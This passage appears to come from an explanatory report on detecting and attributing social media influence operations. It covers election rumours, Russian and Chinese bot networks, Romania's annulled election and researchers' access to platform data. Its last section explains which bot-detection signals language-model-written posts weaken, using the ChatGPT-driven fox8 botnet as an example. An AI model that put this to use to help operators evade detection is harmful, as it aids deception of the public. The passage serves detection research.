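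This is weak evidence of origin. Americans who want to inflame an argument also have good reason to be very partisan and well connected, and they would leave much the same traces. The study was also part of a RAND series on threats from foreign actors, produced for California's emergency services office, so the researchers were looking for foreign interference from the start.

### Evidence that does not need a bot detector

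Better evidence for a domestic shift comes from tracking individual rumours. Four organisations, including the Stanford Internet Observatory and the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, formed the Election Integrity Partnership to track false claims about voting as they spread. Its report, *The Long Fuse* (2021), covers 639 "tickets", each a record of an incident or claim that analysts or their partners flagged between September and November 2020. Two people classified each ticket, and a third resolved their disagreements.

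Fewer than 1% of the tickets, at most six, had an element of foreign interference. Of all the tickets, 72% involved attempts to discredit the election result with false or misleading claims, and 49% involved exaggeration of a real issue, such as a local fault in the voting process. Another common technique was to take material from other places or times out of context.

The most important repeat spreaders were verified accounts belonging to partisan media, influencers and politicians, including Trump and his family. The Election Integrity Partnership's *Repeat Offenders*, written before the vote, described how such accounts took misleading stories from partisan websites such as the Gateway Pundit and Breitbart News. These sites often reframed accurate reports from local newspapers. Verified accounts appeared in only 22% of the tickets, but the same ones appeared repeatedly and had large audiences.

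The tickets are not a random sample of what Americans saw. The partnership's own analysts created 79% of them, and they could search most easily on platforms that gave researchers good access to data. The tickets also covered only claims about elections, so a foreign campaign about race or the pandemic would not appear. The analysts could not always tell when an account was foreign, so the 1% is a minimum. The finding about repeat spreaders is much more reliable, because these people posted under their own names and researchers did not need a detector to identify them.

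### How three rumours grew

Three rumours from that autumn show how organised the distortion was. In late September, a journalist at the conservative outlet The Blaze posted a source's photographs of election envelopes in a dumpster in Sonoma County, California. They were empty envelopes from the 2018 election, which officials were throwing away as the rules allowed. The claim that someone had dumped ballots spread through 45,000 tweets in about 36 hours. Three-quarters of these either shared the journalist's post or linked to an article by the Gateway Pundit.

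SharpieGate began with ordinary voters. On election day, officials in parts of Chicago and Arizona handed out felt-tip pens, which dry quickly and don't smear the counting machines. The ink bled through the paper. A Chicago voter with few followers tweeted about this at half past six in the morning, and nobody responded. Others began telling people to bring their own pens. That evening an activist in Arizona posted a Facebook video in which a woman claimed that the pens were invalidating votes. When Fox News called Arizona for Biden, the worry turned into an accusation of fraud.

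Five tweets accounted for half of the rumour's growth on Twitter overnight, and three of them came from people with small followings. One of these people, a woman in Arizona, received almost 9,000 retweets. She deleted her posts after reading a correction from the county, but too late to make much difference. The next day Matt Schlapp, a conservative political operative, passed on the claim, Trump's sons joined in, and users posted more than 80,000 tweets about it in an hour and a half, or almost 900 a minute. At that rate, a method that linked accounts for retweeting the same post within a minute would have connected many people who had never heard of one another.

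MaidenGate, a rumour that appeared a week after the vote, had something closer to an organiser. A blogger with 86,000 followers said that someone had voted in Michigan under her mother's former name, and asked her followers to check the records for their own old names. She collected and reposted the replies. An activist who had helped found the Stop the Steal movement interviewed her in a live broadcast, and his team wrote a shared document on how to file complaints. No evidence for the rumour emerged, but it spread to 140,000 tweets, 70% of which shared, quoted or mentioned her posts.

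Researchers call this pattern participatory disinformation and compare it with improvisation, in which leaders set the theme and supporters supply the material. Trump had predicted a rigged election for months, and the campaign's "Army for Trump" recruited supporters to watch the polls and gave them online forms for reporting problems. People went to vote expecting fraud, so a leaking pen looked like proof of it. They tagged well-known accounts to get attention, and influencers picked out the most striking reports and passed them on to people with millions of followers.

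"Self-organised" therefore only partly describes 2020. No office gave out scripts, and many of the people who spread the rumours believed them. But the movement had famous leaders who told followers what to look for and decided which discoveries became national news. The Election Integrity Partnership likewise found claims moving both up from ordinary users and down from politicians and the media.

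The organisers of this distortion also acted openly, unlike those behind the campaigns that researchers had learned to look for after 2016. One of them was Charlie Kirk, the founder of Turning Point USA, whose affiliate had paid the teenagers in Phoenix. Kirk also promoted both SharpieGate and MaidenGate, but he used his own account, so no rule against fake identities applied.

### Enforcement against real people

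In an internal review of how it had handled Stop the Steal, Facebook similarly found that its policies against fake accounts were unsuited to a movement of real ones. In September 2021, it announced a rule on coordinated social harm to try to fill that gap.

The partnership's records show the same difficulty on several platforms. In December 2020 its researchers checked 4,832 links from their tickets. The platforms had labelled 21% of the posts, and 13% had disappeared, though users may have deleted some of those themselves. The other 65% showed no visible action. Posts involving phishing or fake official accounts were the most likely to have disappeared. Those cases involved posing as someone else, so the rules they broke did not cover a real voter who was mistaken about felt-tip pens.

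Sincere partisans were not the only people acting together in that election, however. In *Multifaceted online coordinated behavior in the 2020 US presidential election*, Tardelli, Nizzoli and colleagues (2024) used the network approach that Nizzoli and colleagues had applied to the 2019 British election. They found moderate groups with a genuine interest in the debate, conspiratorial groups that spread false information, and foreign networks that tried to interfere in the debate or used it to promote their own causes. Automation was common among the conspiratorial groups and the far-right foreign ones. Domestic and foreign manipulation were both present, so the reported shift was at most a change in the balance between them.

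### Did the shift last?

Studies of the 2024 election again found both. For *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024), Cinus, Luceri and Minici collected posts from May and June 2024 on X, Facebook and Telegram, a messaging app with public channels. They flagged 764 accounts on X, 233 on Telegram and 25 on Facebook for sharing unusually similar sets of links or nearly identical text.

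Flagged accounts across the platforms shared more domestic than Russian material. They linked most often to The Gateway Pundit, which had helped to spread the Sonoma rumour, with 23,513 links. They linked 2,117 times to Ruptly, a video service owned by the Russian state broadcaster RT. About 1% of the Telegram channels posted nearly half of all the links to Russian state media. The researchers saw this as a possible foreign operation, although someone who simply agrees with RT might share it just as often.

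QAnon had also changed. In the summer of 2020, 140,000 Twitter users posted its slogan. On Telegram in 2024, 57 channels with very similar posts used it 1,260 times, while the thousands of other channels used it 520 times in total. Comparing the two platforms is risky, but by 2024 QAnon looked less like a mass movement than a few channels repeating one another.

Cinus and colleagues call everything they flagged inauthentic, but their evidence does not fully support this. All 16 Facebook accounts with matching texts belonged to The Young Turks, a left-leaning American media network openly promoting its own material. On X, 19 accounts stood out largely because they kept sharing Fox News. The small share of accounts flagged, about 0.4% on both X and Facebook, does not show that coordination was rare, because the text method kept only the 0.5% of accounts most central in the network.

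Minici, Cinus and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering coordinated cross-platform information operations*, found stronger evidence of deception. In 17.8 million election tweets they identified 34 accounts on X that shared the same links, and 15 of these had the same sentence in their profiles, including the misspelling "clik". The accounts promoted a YouTube channel and several imitation news sites, four of which carried identical pro-Trump articles. By late October, X had suspended only eight of the accounts.

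The researchers could not determine who ran this network. The broken English in some headlines might suggest a foreign author, but a careless American spammer could also have written them, and the sites might have existed mainly to attract clicks. If the operators were American, the case would be domestic but not self-organised, a combination the reported shift leaves out.

The domestic distortion of 2020 did not return in the same form in 2024. Issue One, an American group that campaigns on election reform, reported that foreign influence operations continued during the campaign, but that claims of widespread cheating died down on election night, when Trump won. The stolen-election story had depended on a candidate who lost and refused to accept it, and Trump's victory gave his supporters little reason to search for evidence of fraud. The events of 2020 may therefore reflect that particular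 defeat more than a lasting change in how people manipulate social media.

Foreign campaigns have continued since then, as X's takedowns in 2026 show, but they no longer always need fake American personas. Minici and colleagues cite a U.S. government disclosure in 2024 that Russian state media had recruited influencers to spread content. Such an influencer can be a real person with a real audience and sincere opinions. Nothing in the account's public behaviour would then distinguish it from a domestic movement, and the evidence of foreign involvement would be in contracts and payments.

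## Influence operations: how a campaign is traced to its organiser

Contracts and payments matter because an influence operation needs an organiser. Pamment and Smith (2022), in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, define one as an "organised attempt to achieve a specific effect among a target audience", often by manipulative means. They assume that someone planned the campaign to serve an interest. The campaign does not have to succeed, so paid posters whom nobody reads are still running an influence operation. SharpieGate reached far more people but was not an influence operation, because the voters who started it had no organiser.

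Attribution is the finding that a particular person, company or state organised a campaign. Working out what the campaign achieved is a separate task that requires different data.

### What Russian accounts achieved in 2016

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, measured the effects of the agency's campaign on American voters. The polling company YouGov had surveyed 1,496 Americans who agreed to share their Twitter usernames. It questioned them in April 2016, during the election campaign and just before the election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion tweets from the accounts these people followed and picked out those from accounts that Twitter had listed as part of foreign campaigns. They counted a tweet as an exposure if it could have appeared in someone's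 feed, because they could not know which tweets people had read.

About 63% of the respondents could have seen at least one Russian tweet, which suggests a reach of 32 million Americans. But 1% of respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, respondents were exposed to an average of about four Russian tweets a day, though the median was zero, compared with averages of 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Most of the Russian tweets reached respondents through retweets by ordinary accounts. Self-described strong Republicans were exposed to about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mostly reached people who already leaned towards Trump.

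Eady and colleagues compared each person's answers on eight issues, such as the border wall, before and after the campaign. People with more exposure did not change their views in any consistent direction. For 17 of 18 measures of opinion and polarisation, they could rule out a relationship with exposure larger than a fifth of a standard deviation.

The results for votes were similar. The model's best estimate was that the observed exposure reduced support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. Even the upper estimate would not have changed the election result, if people who didn't use Twitter were unaffected. About 21% of adults used Twitter, so if a net 0.78% of its users had switched from Clinton to Trump, that would be about 0.16% of all voters. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the margin would have moved by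 about 0.33 points. That is more than Trump's margin in Michigan (0.23 points) but less than his margins in Pennsylvania (0.72) and Wisconsin (0.77), and Clinton needed all three states to win.

This is strong evidence against a large effect on Twitter, but nobody assigned the tweets at random, and the estimates depend heavily on a small number of very exposed people. The study did not cover Facebook or the hacking of Democratic emails. It also relied on Twitter's list of Russian accounts, which the researchers could not check. They suggest that the campaign may have had its greatest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which damaged trust in elections.

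Other researchers have found similarly small audiences. In October 2022 Twitter shared data on six networks, three linked to China and three to Iran, that had targeted the American midterm elections. The Stanford Internet Observatory and DFRLab analysed 705,864 tweets from these networks and found that 84% had no likes, as DiResta, who worked on the Stanford team, recounts. The most successful tweet, however, had 31,303 engagements.

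### Ranking the evidence

Pamment and Smith sort evidence for attribution into four types. Technical evidence consists of digital traces such as log-in records, and behavioural evidence concerns an organiser's known methods. Contextual evidence covers content, politics and motive. The fourth type is a legal and ethical assessment of whether assigning blame is proportionate. They also distinguish between evidence open to anyone, evidence held by companies and classified material held by governments, though few analysts have access to all three.

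The framework does not rank the evidence, but some kinds identify an organiser more directly than others and are harder to fake.

| Rank | Evidence | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internal documents and testimony | Who gave the orders, and why | Forgery, selective leaks, charges that no court has tested |
| 2 | Payments | Who funded the work | Agencies stand between client and poster, and the client may not know what they did |
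| 3 | Platform logs | Which accounts share an operator or device | Rented servers and purchased accounts hide the operator |
| 4 | Account location | The country an account seems to post from | A virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country, changes it |
| 5 | Working hours and language | A likely time zone or native language | Many countries share both, and staff can work shifts |
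| 6 | Who benefits | A possible motive | Many people may want the same outcome |

Documents rank first because they can show who was responsible for which accounts, as the emails in the South Korean case did. In April 2023 American prosecutors charged 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security with running thousands of fake personas from a building in Beijing. Investigators had obtained the group's guide to creating accounts, according to *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government. The guide told members to use temporary email addresses and avoid seeming to flood a platform. Prosecutors also said the group rewarded officers who ran several personas without detection. The rewards gave officers a reason to hide well, which the South Korean agents had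 lacked. These are allegations, and the officers are unlikely to face trial in the United States.

A payment record can identify a campaign's funder without showing whether the funder knew how the campaign was run. In the Phoenix case, for example, the client of the firm Rally Forge may not have known about the fake accounts.

Platform logs are good evidence that one operator controls many accounts, but weaker evidence of who employs that operator. DiResta writes that Twitter's logs might make the company confident that a network operated from China without establishing who ran it or whether the government directed it.

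Account location is easier to fake. Since November 2025, X profiles have shown the country where X believes the account is based, but a VPN can make that wrong. An organiser can also buy accounts from another country. Zhang reports that Graphika traced part of Spamouflage, a long-running network linked to the Chinese state, to an account seller that it judged to be based in Bangladesh. An investigator who relied on location alone could have wrongly attributed the campaign to Bangladesh.

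Working hours are even weaker evidence of location, because Moscow is in the same time zone as Istanbul, Riyadh and Nairobi. The Internet Research Agency's staff also worked shifts to match American time.

Motive is the weakest clue to who organised a campaign. During protests against China's COVID-19 lockdowns in late 2022, advertisements for sex and gambling filled Twitter searches for Chinese cities and buried news of the demonstrations. Many people blamed Beijing. DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) concluded that the bots were advertising their services and had hidden the protests by coincidence. In January 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said that the Chinese government floods searches with pornography during unrest and could draw on five to ten million accounts registered before X tightened sign-ups. Both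 explanations may be right, since they concern different years, but the search results would look much the same whether the spam came from advertisers or the government.

Several clues are more convincing together than alone only if they have separate causes. If an organiser hires a contractor in another country, the location, language and working hours will all point to the contractor, so they count as one clue.

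### Inferring an organiser from the shape of a campaign

Without documents or payment records, researchers can still study how a campaign was built. Thiele, Milzner and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation*, call the organisers "principals" and try to infer their characteristics from what outsiders can see. They define coordinated social media manipulation by its intent to influence and deceive, partly because they think Meta's term, "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", confuses inauthenticity with manipulative intent.

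The Weizenbaum Institute's *Are we being manipulated?* (2026) draws on a review of 62 studies to choose three visible features of a campaign that give clues about its organiser. Scale is the number of accounts, posts and platforms, and how long the campaign lasted. Elaborateness is how carefully the content was made, from spam to stories written for a particular political identity. Disguise ranges from generic fake profiles to hijacked real accounts and deleted posts. Large, elaborate or well-disguised campaigns cost more, so they suggest an organiser with greater resources. Strong disguise also suggests that exposure would hurt the organiser, for example through sanctions or a loss of reputation.

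Each feature can be high or low, which gives eight types.

| Strategy | Scale | Content | Strong disguise (high stakes) | Weak disguise (low stakes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass persuasion | Large | Elaborate | Russian accounts posing as Black Lives Matter activists | Known cases |
| Flooding | Large | Simple | Known cases | Accounts repeating identical messages during the Syrian civil war |
| Targeting | Small | Elaborate | Known cases | No clear case |
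| Niche amplification | Small | Simple | Invented British users promoting China's ambassador in London | Known cases |

The empty cell may mean that such campaigns are rare or that detectors miss them.

*Attributing coordinated social media manipulation* derives the link between disguise and stakes from a model of the organiser's choice:

expected value = p(success) × value of success − [1 − p(success)] × cost of failure − p(detection) × p(punishment if detected) × cost of punishment − cost of the campaign

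For example, suppose a campaign has a 10% chance of achieving something worth 150, a failed campaign loses only what was spent on it, and half of detected campaigns are punished.

| | Crude version | Disguised version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the campaign | 2 | 8 |
| Chance of detection | 80% | 20% |
| Expected value if punishment costs 40 | −3 | 3 |
| Expected value if punishment costs 2 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

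An organiser has reason to spend money on disguising a campaign only if they fear punishment, so an investigator who sees a crude campaign can guess that its organiser had little fear of it.

That inference can fail if the organiser was careless or its contractor did poor work, as in South Korea. It also depends on what disguise costs, and the Weizenbaum Institute notes that language models could make elaborate campaigns much cheaper. The typology can narrow the list of suspects, but several governments could be rich and have much to lose.

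### X's Chinese accounts and American data centres

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which had posted on American AI and energy policy. *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) reports that the posts blamed data centres for higher electricity bills and strain on the grid, and that cartoons showed data centre operators getting rich at the public's expense. X linked the accounts to China but gave no details about who ran them, their ties to the country or the posts' reach, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. X also did not explain what the rest of the accounts were doing.

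Darren Linvill of Clemson University looked for the posts in an archive that keeps data from suspended accounts. He searched for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots (Stan, 2026, *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*). The search returned 90 posts, all from January, and many linked to local news about an electricity auction run by PJM, a regional grid operator. Linvill identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement, each of which had posted two or three times before X suspended it.

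The missing engagement also makes it less likely that the 200,000 accounts of 2026 worked like the Chinese operation Twitter described in 2020, in which about 150,000 accounts amplified 23,750 core accounts. If they had, the posts Linvill found should have had likes or reposts. But X may have suspended the 59 accounts before any amplification began, and a search for one hashtag would miss accounts in the group that never used it.

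X's attribution to China has some outside support. TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026) notes that at least two of X's example images had also appeared in a June report by OpenAI about ChatGPT users in China. Two companies with separate records linked the same images to China, which is better evidence than either company's claim alone, though neither has shown that the Chinese government ordered the campaign.

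Berrien's Daily Wire article, *X Smashes Massive Chinese Bot Army Targeting American Energy, AI Supremacy*, went much further, claiming that the bots were prompting states such as Maine to ban new data centres. Ninety posts without engagement could not do that. Opposition also grew after those accounts had gone quiet. The posts that Linvill found dated from January. In a University of Pennsylvania survey in early August, 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 12 points more than in February and March.

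The polls also show opposition across party lines. In a YouGov survey cited by Walker, 47% of Americans said new data centres were bad for the country and 24% said they were good. About 60% of Democrats, 48% of independents and 33% of Republicans called them bad. Walker adds that large numbers of residents have attended council meetings. TechRadar describes the operation as amplifying concerns that Americans already had, and many of these have some basis in data.

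A campaign's existence is therefore poor evidence about whether the people on its side are sincere. Foreign operators have reason to choose popular grievances, because real users will then do most of the spreading. Russian accounts used this approach when they posed as Black Lives Matter activists. X may have missed other Chinese accounts that reached more people, but anyone arguing that the opposition was manufactured would need to find those accounts and show that they had an audience.

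X also had an interest in the subject. Walker notes that its owner, Elon Musk, has AI businesses that depend on data centres. That is a reason to want the evidence published, though it does not make the finding false. X released screenshots and totals, whereas Twitter used to share full data on such networks with outside researchers.

### Did "Russian bots" fall silent in October 2026?

Ukrainian drones struck three data centres owned by the Russian technology company Yandex between 7 and 11 October 2026. Posts on X soon claimed that the strikes had silenced Russian-run accounts among supporters of Germany's far-right AfD, Donald Trump and the British party Reform UK. Six of these posts drew 6.3 million views. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* checked the claims but did not confirm them.

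The most-shared chart came from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. It showed that automated traffic from Yandex had fallen to 0.4% of its recent high by 11 October. Most of that traffic comes from the crawler that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine. A crawler stops when its data centre loses power, but that is not evidence of who posts about German politics. One version of the chart, with 674,000 views, had the Reform UK logo beside it, although the data did not concern the party.

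Graphika then compared activity in the communities. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts around the AfD published 40,365 posts, 4% fewer than the 42,040 published by 1,037 accounts a week earlier. That fall was small compared with ordinary Sunday changes, which had reached 38% in the previous 11 weeks. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking communities.

Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, had shared a different chart, which showed activity around the AfD falling by 30% and then 56%. The chart included no platform or source. The French newspaper Le Parisien repeated the claim the next day.

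Graphika's figures rule out a collapse, but they can't show that the AfD community contained no Russian accounts. If 20 of the 1,037 accounts were Russian and posted as often as the rest, their silence would remove about 800 posts, or 2%, which is too small to distinguish from normal variation. The premise was also weak, because Russian operators do not need Yandex's servers. The Internet Research Agency had rented servers in the United States ten years earlier.

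An outage could still be a useful test if researchers looked at individual accounts. They would need a group that went quiet within minutes of a strike and returned when the service did, along with a control group that did not. Even then, this would show that the accounts relied on Yandex, but investigators would still have to find out who ran them.

### Romania's annulled election

A mistaken attribution matters more when a court has to act on it quickly. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. Few pollsters had expected him to do well. He had campaigned largely on TikTok and declared no spending. On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified reports from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. Two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the election, after Romanians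 abroad had begun voting in the second round.

According to the intelligence reports, about 25,000 TikTok accounts became very active in the two weeks before the vote. Almost 800 of them dated from 2016 and had done little until then. One user paid $381,000 in a month to TikTok users who promoted Georgescu. The interior ministry described a campaign in which influencers listed the qualities of an ideal president under a hashtag meaning "balance and uprightness". The influencers named no candidate, but commenters under the videos named Georgescu. The ministry compared this with a campaign that Russia ran in Ukraine before the invasion.

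Later that month Snoop, a Romanian investigative website, reported that the tax authority had traced the payments for the hashtag campaign to the National Liberal Party, which belonged to the governing coalition and had its own candidate. The marketing agency the party had hired confirmed the work but said that someone had changed the hashtag it proposed.

The payment record was better evidence than the resemblance to a Russian campaign, and it pointed to a domestic funder, but it did not show who wrote the comments. Georgescu's supporters may have taken over a rival's advertising on their own, or someone may have organised them to do so. The Liberals' contract also does not explain the 25,000 accounts.

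In March 2025 police arrested Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian businessman whom prosecutors accused of corrupting voters by giving hundreds of thousands of dollars to TikTok users who promoted Georgescu. In September 2025 the prosecutor general charged Georgescu over an alleged plan to overturn the constitutional order after the annulment, and said that Russia had waged a hybrid campaign against Romania. Georgescu denies wrongdoing. The charges against him concern events after the vote, so a conviction would not establish who ran the TikTok accounts.

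The court relied on the manipulation of voters through opaque use of digital technology and on undeclared campaign funding. Either could be unlawful whoever was responsible, so the court did not need to name Russia. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, nevertheless said in January 2025 that courts should not annul an election on classified intelligence alone, because the parties must be able to see and contest the evidence.

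The Romanian case shows why investigators should attribute the parts of a campaign separately. Influencers, commenters, dormant accounts and a wealthy donor all helped the same candidate, but they could have had one organiser or several acting independently.

### What a platform's label proves

The public usually learns about an influence operation from a platform's announcement. The announcement is good evidence that the accounts broke the company's rules and shared an operator, because the company can see devices and log-ins. It is weaker evidence of which country the operation came from, and weaker still of whether a government was behind it. Pamment and Smith found that an actor was clearly named in about two-thirds of 520 takedowns in a public database. Some attributions to governments and political parties used phrases such as "individuals associated with", whose meaning was not always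 clear. Business concerns also affect the wording, since a company may worry about losing a market or provoking regulators.

Research reports often repeat the company's conclusion. Pamment and Smith examined 59 reports by 24 organisations. Nineteen made their own attribution, 26 cited someone else's, ten added evidence to another body's attribution, and four made none. The platforms often alerted selected researchers before a takedown and suggested what to look at, but did not share the technical records behind the decision. When a company and a research group name the same country, the two attributions may therefore not be independent.

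Labels also cover only the campaigns that the company caught, which can distort what researchers learn from the archives. If a platform caught 60% of 70 careless campaigns and 10% of 30 careful ones, its archive would contain 42 careless campaigns and three careful ones. A researcher who generalised from that archive would conclude that 93% of campaigns are careless, when the real figure is 70%. Milzner, Thiele and Gong (2025) reviewed 83 studies of such campaigns in *Just the tip of the iceberg?*, a title that hints at the same problem. Much of the evidence also comes from Twitter, because Meta and Reddit have released far less.

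Researchers can conclude even less from the absence of a label. About ten months after the United States charged the Chinese police officers, the Press Herald reported that an account allegedly run by their ministry was still on X.

False labels also do harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2022), an American think tank, warns that platforms may censor real people whose posts they mistake for part of an operation. Governments may impose sanctions on the wrong state, and a false accusation before an election could affect the debate or damage trust in the result. The think tank cites the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, when people investigating online named the wrong suspect.

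### Who can still check

Researchers have lost several ways to check such claims, including Twitter's free data service. Twitter shared the datasets on the midterm networks with outside researchers on 26 October 2022, the day before Musk bought the company. The takedown X announced in August 2026 was its first public one in years, according to DiResta. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let journalists and researchers follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, requires an application and excludes most commercial newsrooms.

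The Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024, including one on covert accounts run by contractors linked to the Pentagon. Stanford wound down the group in 2024, after lawsuits and a congressional investigation. The US State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, has also closed.

Critics had accused these groups of helping the government to censor Americans. DiResta, who helped to run the Election Integrity Partnership, replies that the centre sent the partnership 15 relevant tips in 2020. Thirteen mentioned foreign state media, and the researchers passed nine to platforms, which made their own decisions. DiResta is defending work she took part in, but she links to the full documents so that readers can check. Jankowicz told the British Parliament that such accusations had affected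 both researchers and civil servants who respond to disinformation (*Written evidence submitted by Nina Jankowicz, CEO, The American Sunlight Project*).

The loss matters because outsiders could see things that platforms could not. In the 2022 midterm case, Twitter knew which accounts to remove, but Stanford and DFRLab also found activity on Reddit. They could also report how small the audience was, which a company that has just announced a takedown has little reason to emphasise.

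European law offers a partial replacement. The Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union. Article 40(12) requires these platforms to give qualifying researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, access to public data. Article 40(4) allows researchers vetted by a national regulator to request non-public data. This route opened on 29 October 2025. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data.

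Researchers could in principle use the second route to request the technical records behind a takedown, which they have almost never seen. The request must concern a systemic risk in the European Union, such as a threat to elections. That would give someone studying the Romanian vote a strong case, but not someone studying American opinion on data centres. Platforms can object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or weaken their security, and they have long given similar reasons for keeping their detection methods private.

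The European Commission has begun to enforce the first route. In October 2025 it reached a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to access public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers such access.

A separate European regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, requires paid political messages, including those from paid influencers, to carry a label naming their sponsor. Had it applied in Romania in 2024, viewers of a video that counted as political advertising should have been able to see who had paid for it. An organiser who wants to hide will ignore the rule, but investigators can then pursue the breach and demand bank records, which researchers cannot get from a platform.

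## Accounts run by language models: what the old signals still show

Outside researchers can seldom get bank records, so they still depend on what accounts post, when they post it and whom they interact with. Large language models, the software behind ChatGPT, have weakened some of these clues. An operator who used to post one message from fifty accounts can now have a model write a different message for each in fluent English and answer strangers' replies.

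| Signal | Why it worked | When a language model writes the posts |
|---|---|---|
| Copied or templated text | Operators reused one message in many accounts | Much weaker, because each account can have its own wording |
| Clumsy language | Operators wrote in a second language or used crude translation | Much weaker |
| Timing | One person or program ran many accounts | Little changed, since wording does not affect when accounts post |
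| Shared targets | Accounts promoted the same website, person or hashtag | Little changed, as long as the campaign has something to promote |
| Shared infrastructure | Accounts or websites used the same devices or servers | Unchanged, though mostly visible only to platforms |
| Sudden change of behaviour | Operators bought or revived old accounts | Unchanged for accounts with a history |

If the South Korean agents of 2012 had been able to reword the tweets they copied between accounts, few exact matches would have remained. But they would still have retweeted the same posts, tweeted during office hours and gone quiet on the day the campaign was exposed.

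Clumsy language remains a clue because operators don't use a model for everything. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who told ChatGPT to remove any sign that they were Russian from their social media comments. Their website, whose text did not come from OpenAI's models, called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, and Germans call that government the traffic-light coalition.

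### The fox8 network

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, studied 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. They found the accounts because some operators mistakenly let them post ChatGPT's refusals of forbidden requests, which often contained the words "as an AI language model". They searched for this phrase in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts.

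In a sample of 100 of these accounts, 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. But some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, which looked like news outlets and copied their articles from real ones. One of them, fox8.news, was unrelated to the real news site fox8.com. The researchers then collected every account that linked to any of the three websites, 1,140 in all.

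The refusals were only the starting point, and the shared targets identified the network. Publicly available data also linked the three websites, which had the same internet address and had all been registered within two days in February 2023.

The follow network is independent evidence that the accounts belonged together, but their links are not, because the researchers used the links to choose the accounts. On average, 14 other members of the network followed each account, and most accounts were close to that average, whereas in a real community a few people have many followers and most have few. Two fox8 accounts were also about 12 times as likely to reply to each other as two accounts in a comparison group of people who had posted the same phrase (0.2% against 0.016%).

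Individually, the accounts looked ordinary. They mixed original tweets, replies and retweets, and some posted selfies stolen from other sites. The bot detector Botometer flagged almost none of them when the threshold was the midpoint of its scale. GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, gave almost every tweet a near-zero probability of being machine-written, including refusals that must have come from ChatGPT.

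OpenAI's own text classifier did better. The researchers averaged its scores over each account's tweets and compared the 1,140 bots with 1,140 human accounts from older research. At the best threshold, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.84. However, the human accounts' scores varied widely. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, that threshold catches about 97% of the bots but also flags about a third of the people. In a group of 1,000 accounts with 10 bots, it would flag all or nearly all of the bots and more than 300 people, so only about 3% of the flagged accounts would be bots.

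A field test roughly matched this calculation. Yang and Menczer applied the threshold to 1,986 randomly sampled accounts, and it flagged 815 (41%). They inspected the 250 highest-scoring accounts and found only a few suspicious ones. Short tweets caused many of the errors, since the classifier gave "thank you" and "amen" scores above 60 out of 100.

The researchers expected later operators to be more careful. A simple filter can keep refusals from being posted, and some freely available models produce far fewer of them. The researchers also warned that their search might be impossible to repeat after Twitter ended free access to its data. Their method is therefore a poor guide to how many networks like fox8 exist now, but researchers still use the fox8 accounts to test new detectors.

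### Measuring how an account's behaviour changes

Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, tested one such detector, which ignores wording altogether. Menczer also worked on this study. The method measures how much an account's habits change over time, and has four steps:

1. Write the account's history as two strings of symbols. One records actions, with T for a post, r for a repost, p for a reply and a dot for a long pause. The other records what each post contained, such as text, a link, a hashtag or an image.
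2. Cut the strings into sessions wherever the account paused for longer than a set time, such as an hour.
3. Measure the distance between each session and the next, from 0 (the same) to 1 (nothing in common).
4. Count how many distances fall into each of ten equal ranges, separately for actions and content. The resulting 20 numbers describe the account.

One way to measure distance uses a file compressor:

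distance = [C(s₁s₂) − min(C(s₁), C(s₂))] / max(C(s₁), C(s₂))

Here C is the size of a string after compression, and s₁s₂ is the two sessions joined together. If the second session repeats the first, the joined string takes up hardly more space than one session, so the distance is close to 0. If the sessions have no pattern in common, it takes up about as much space as both separately, and the distance is close to 1.

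The classifier then finds the labelled accounts whose 20 numbers are most similar to the new account's and gives the new account the label most of them have. Ordinary users usually changed a little from one stretch of activity to the next. Some bots hardly changed, while others changed drastically, perhaps because someone had given the account a new purpose. The Internet Research Agency's @TEN_GOP switched between activity that looked natural and long repetitive runs.

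An account can also change abruptly just once. OpenAI describes Focus Lens News, an X account with 17,000 followers that was created under another name in November 2014, tweeted for three days, and then posted nothing until mid-2024. A language model can write good new posts for such an account, but it cannot fill the gap in its posting history.

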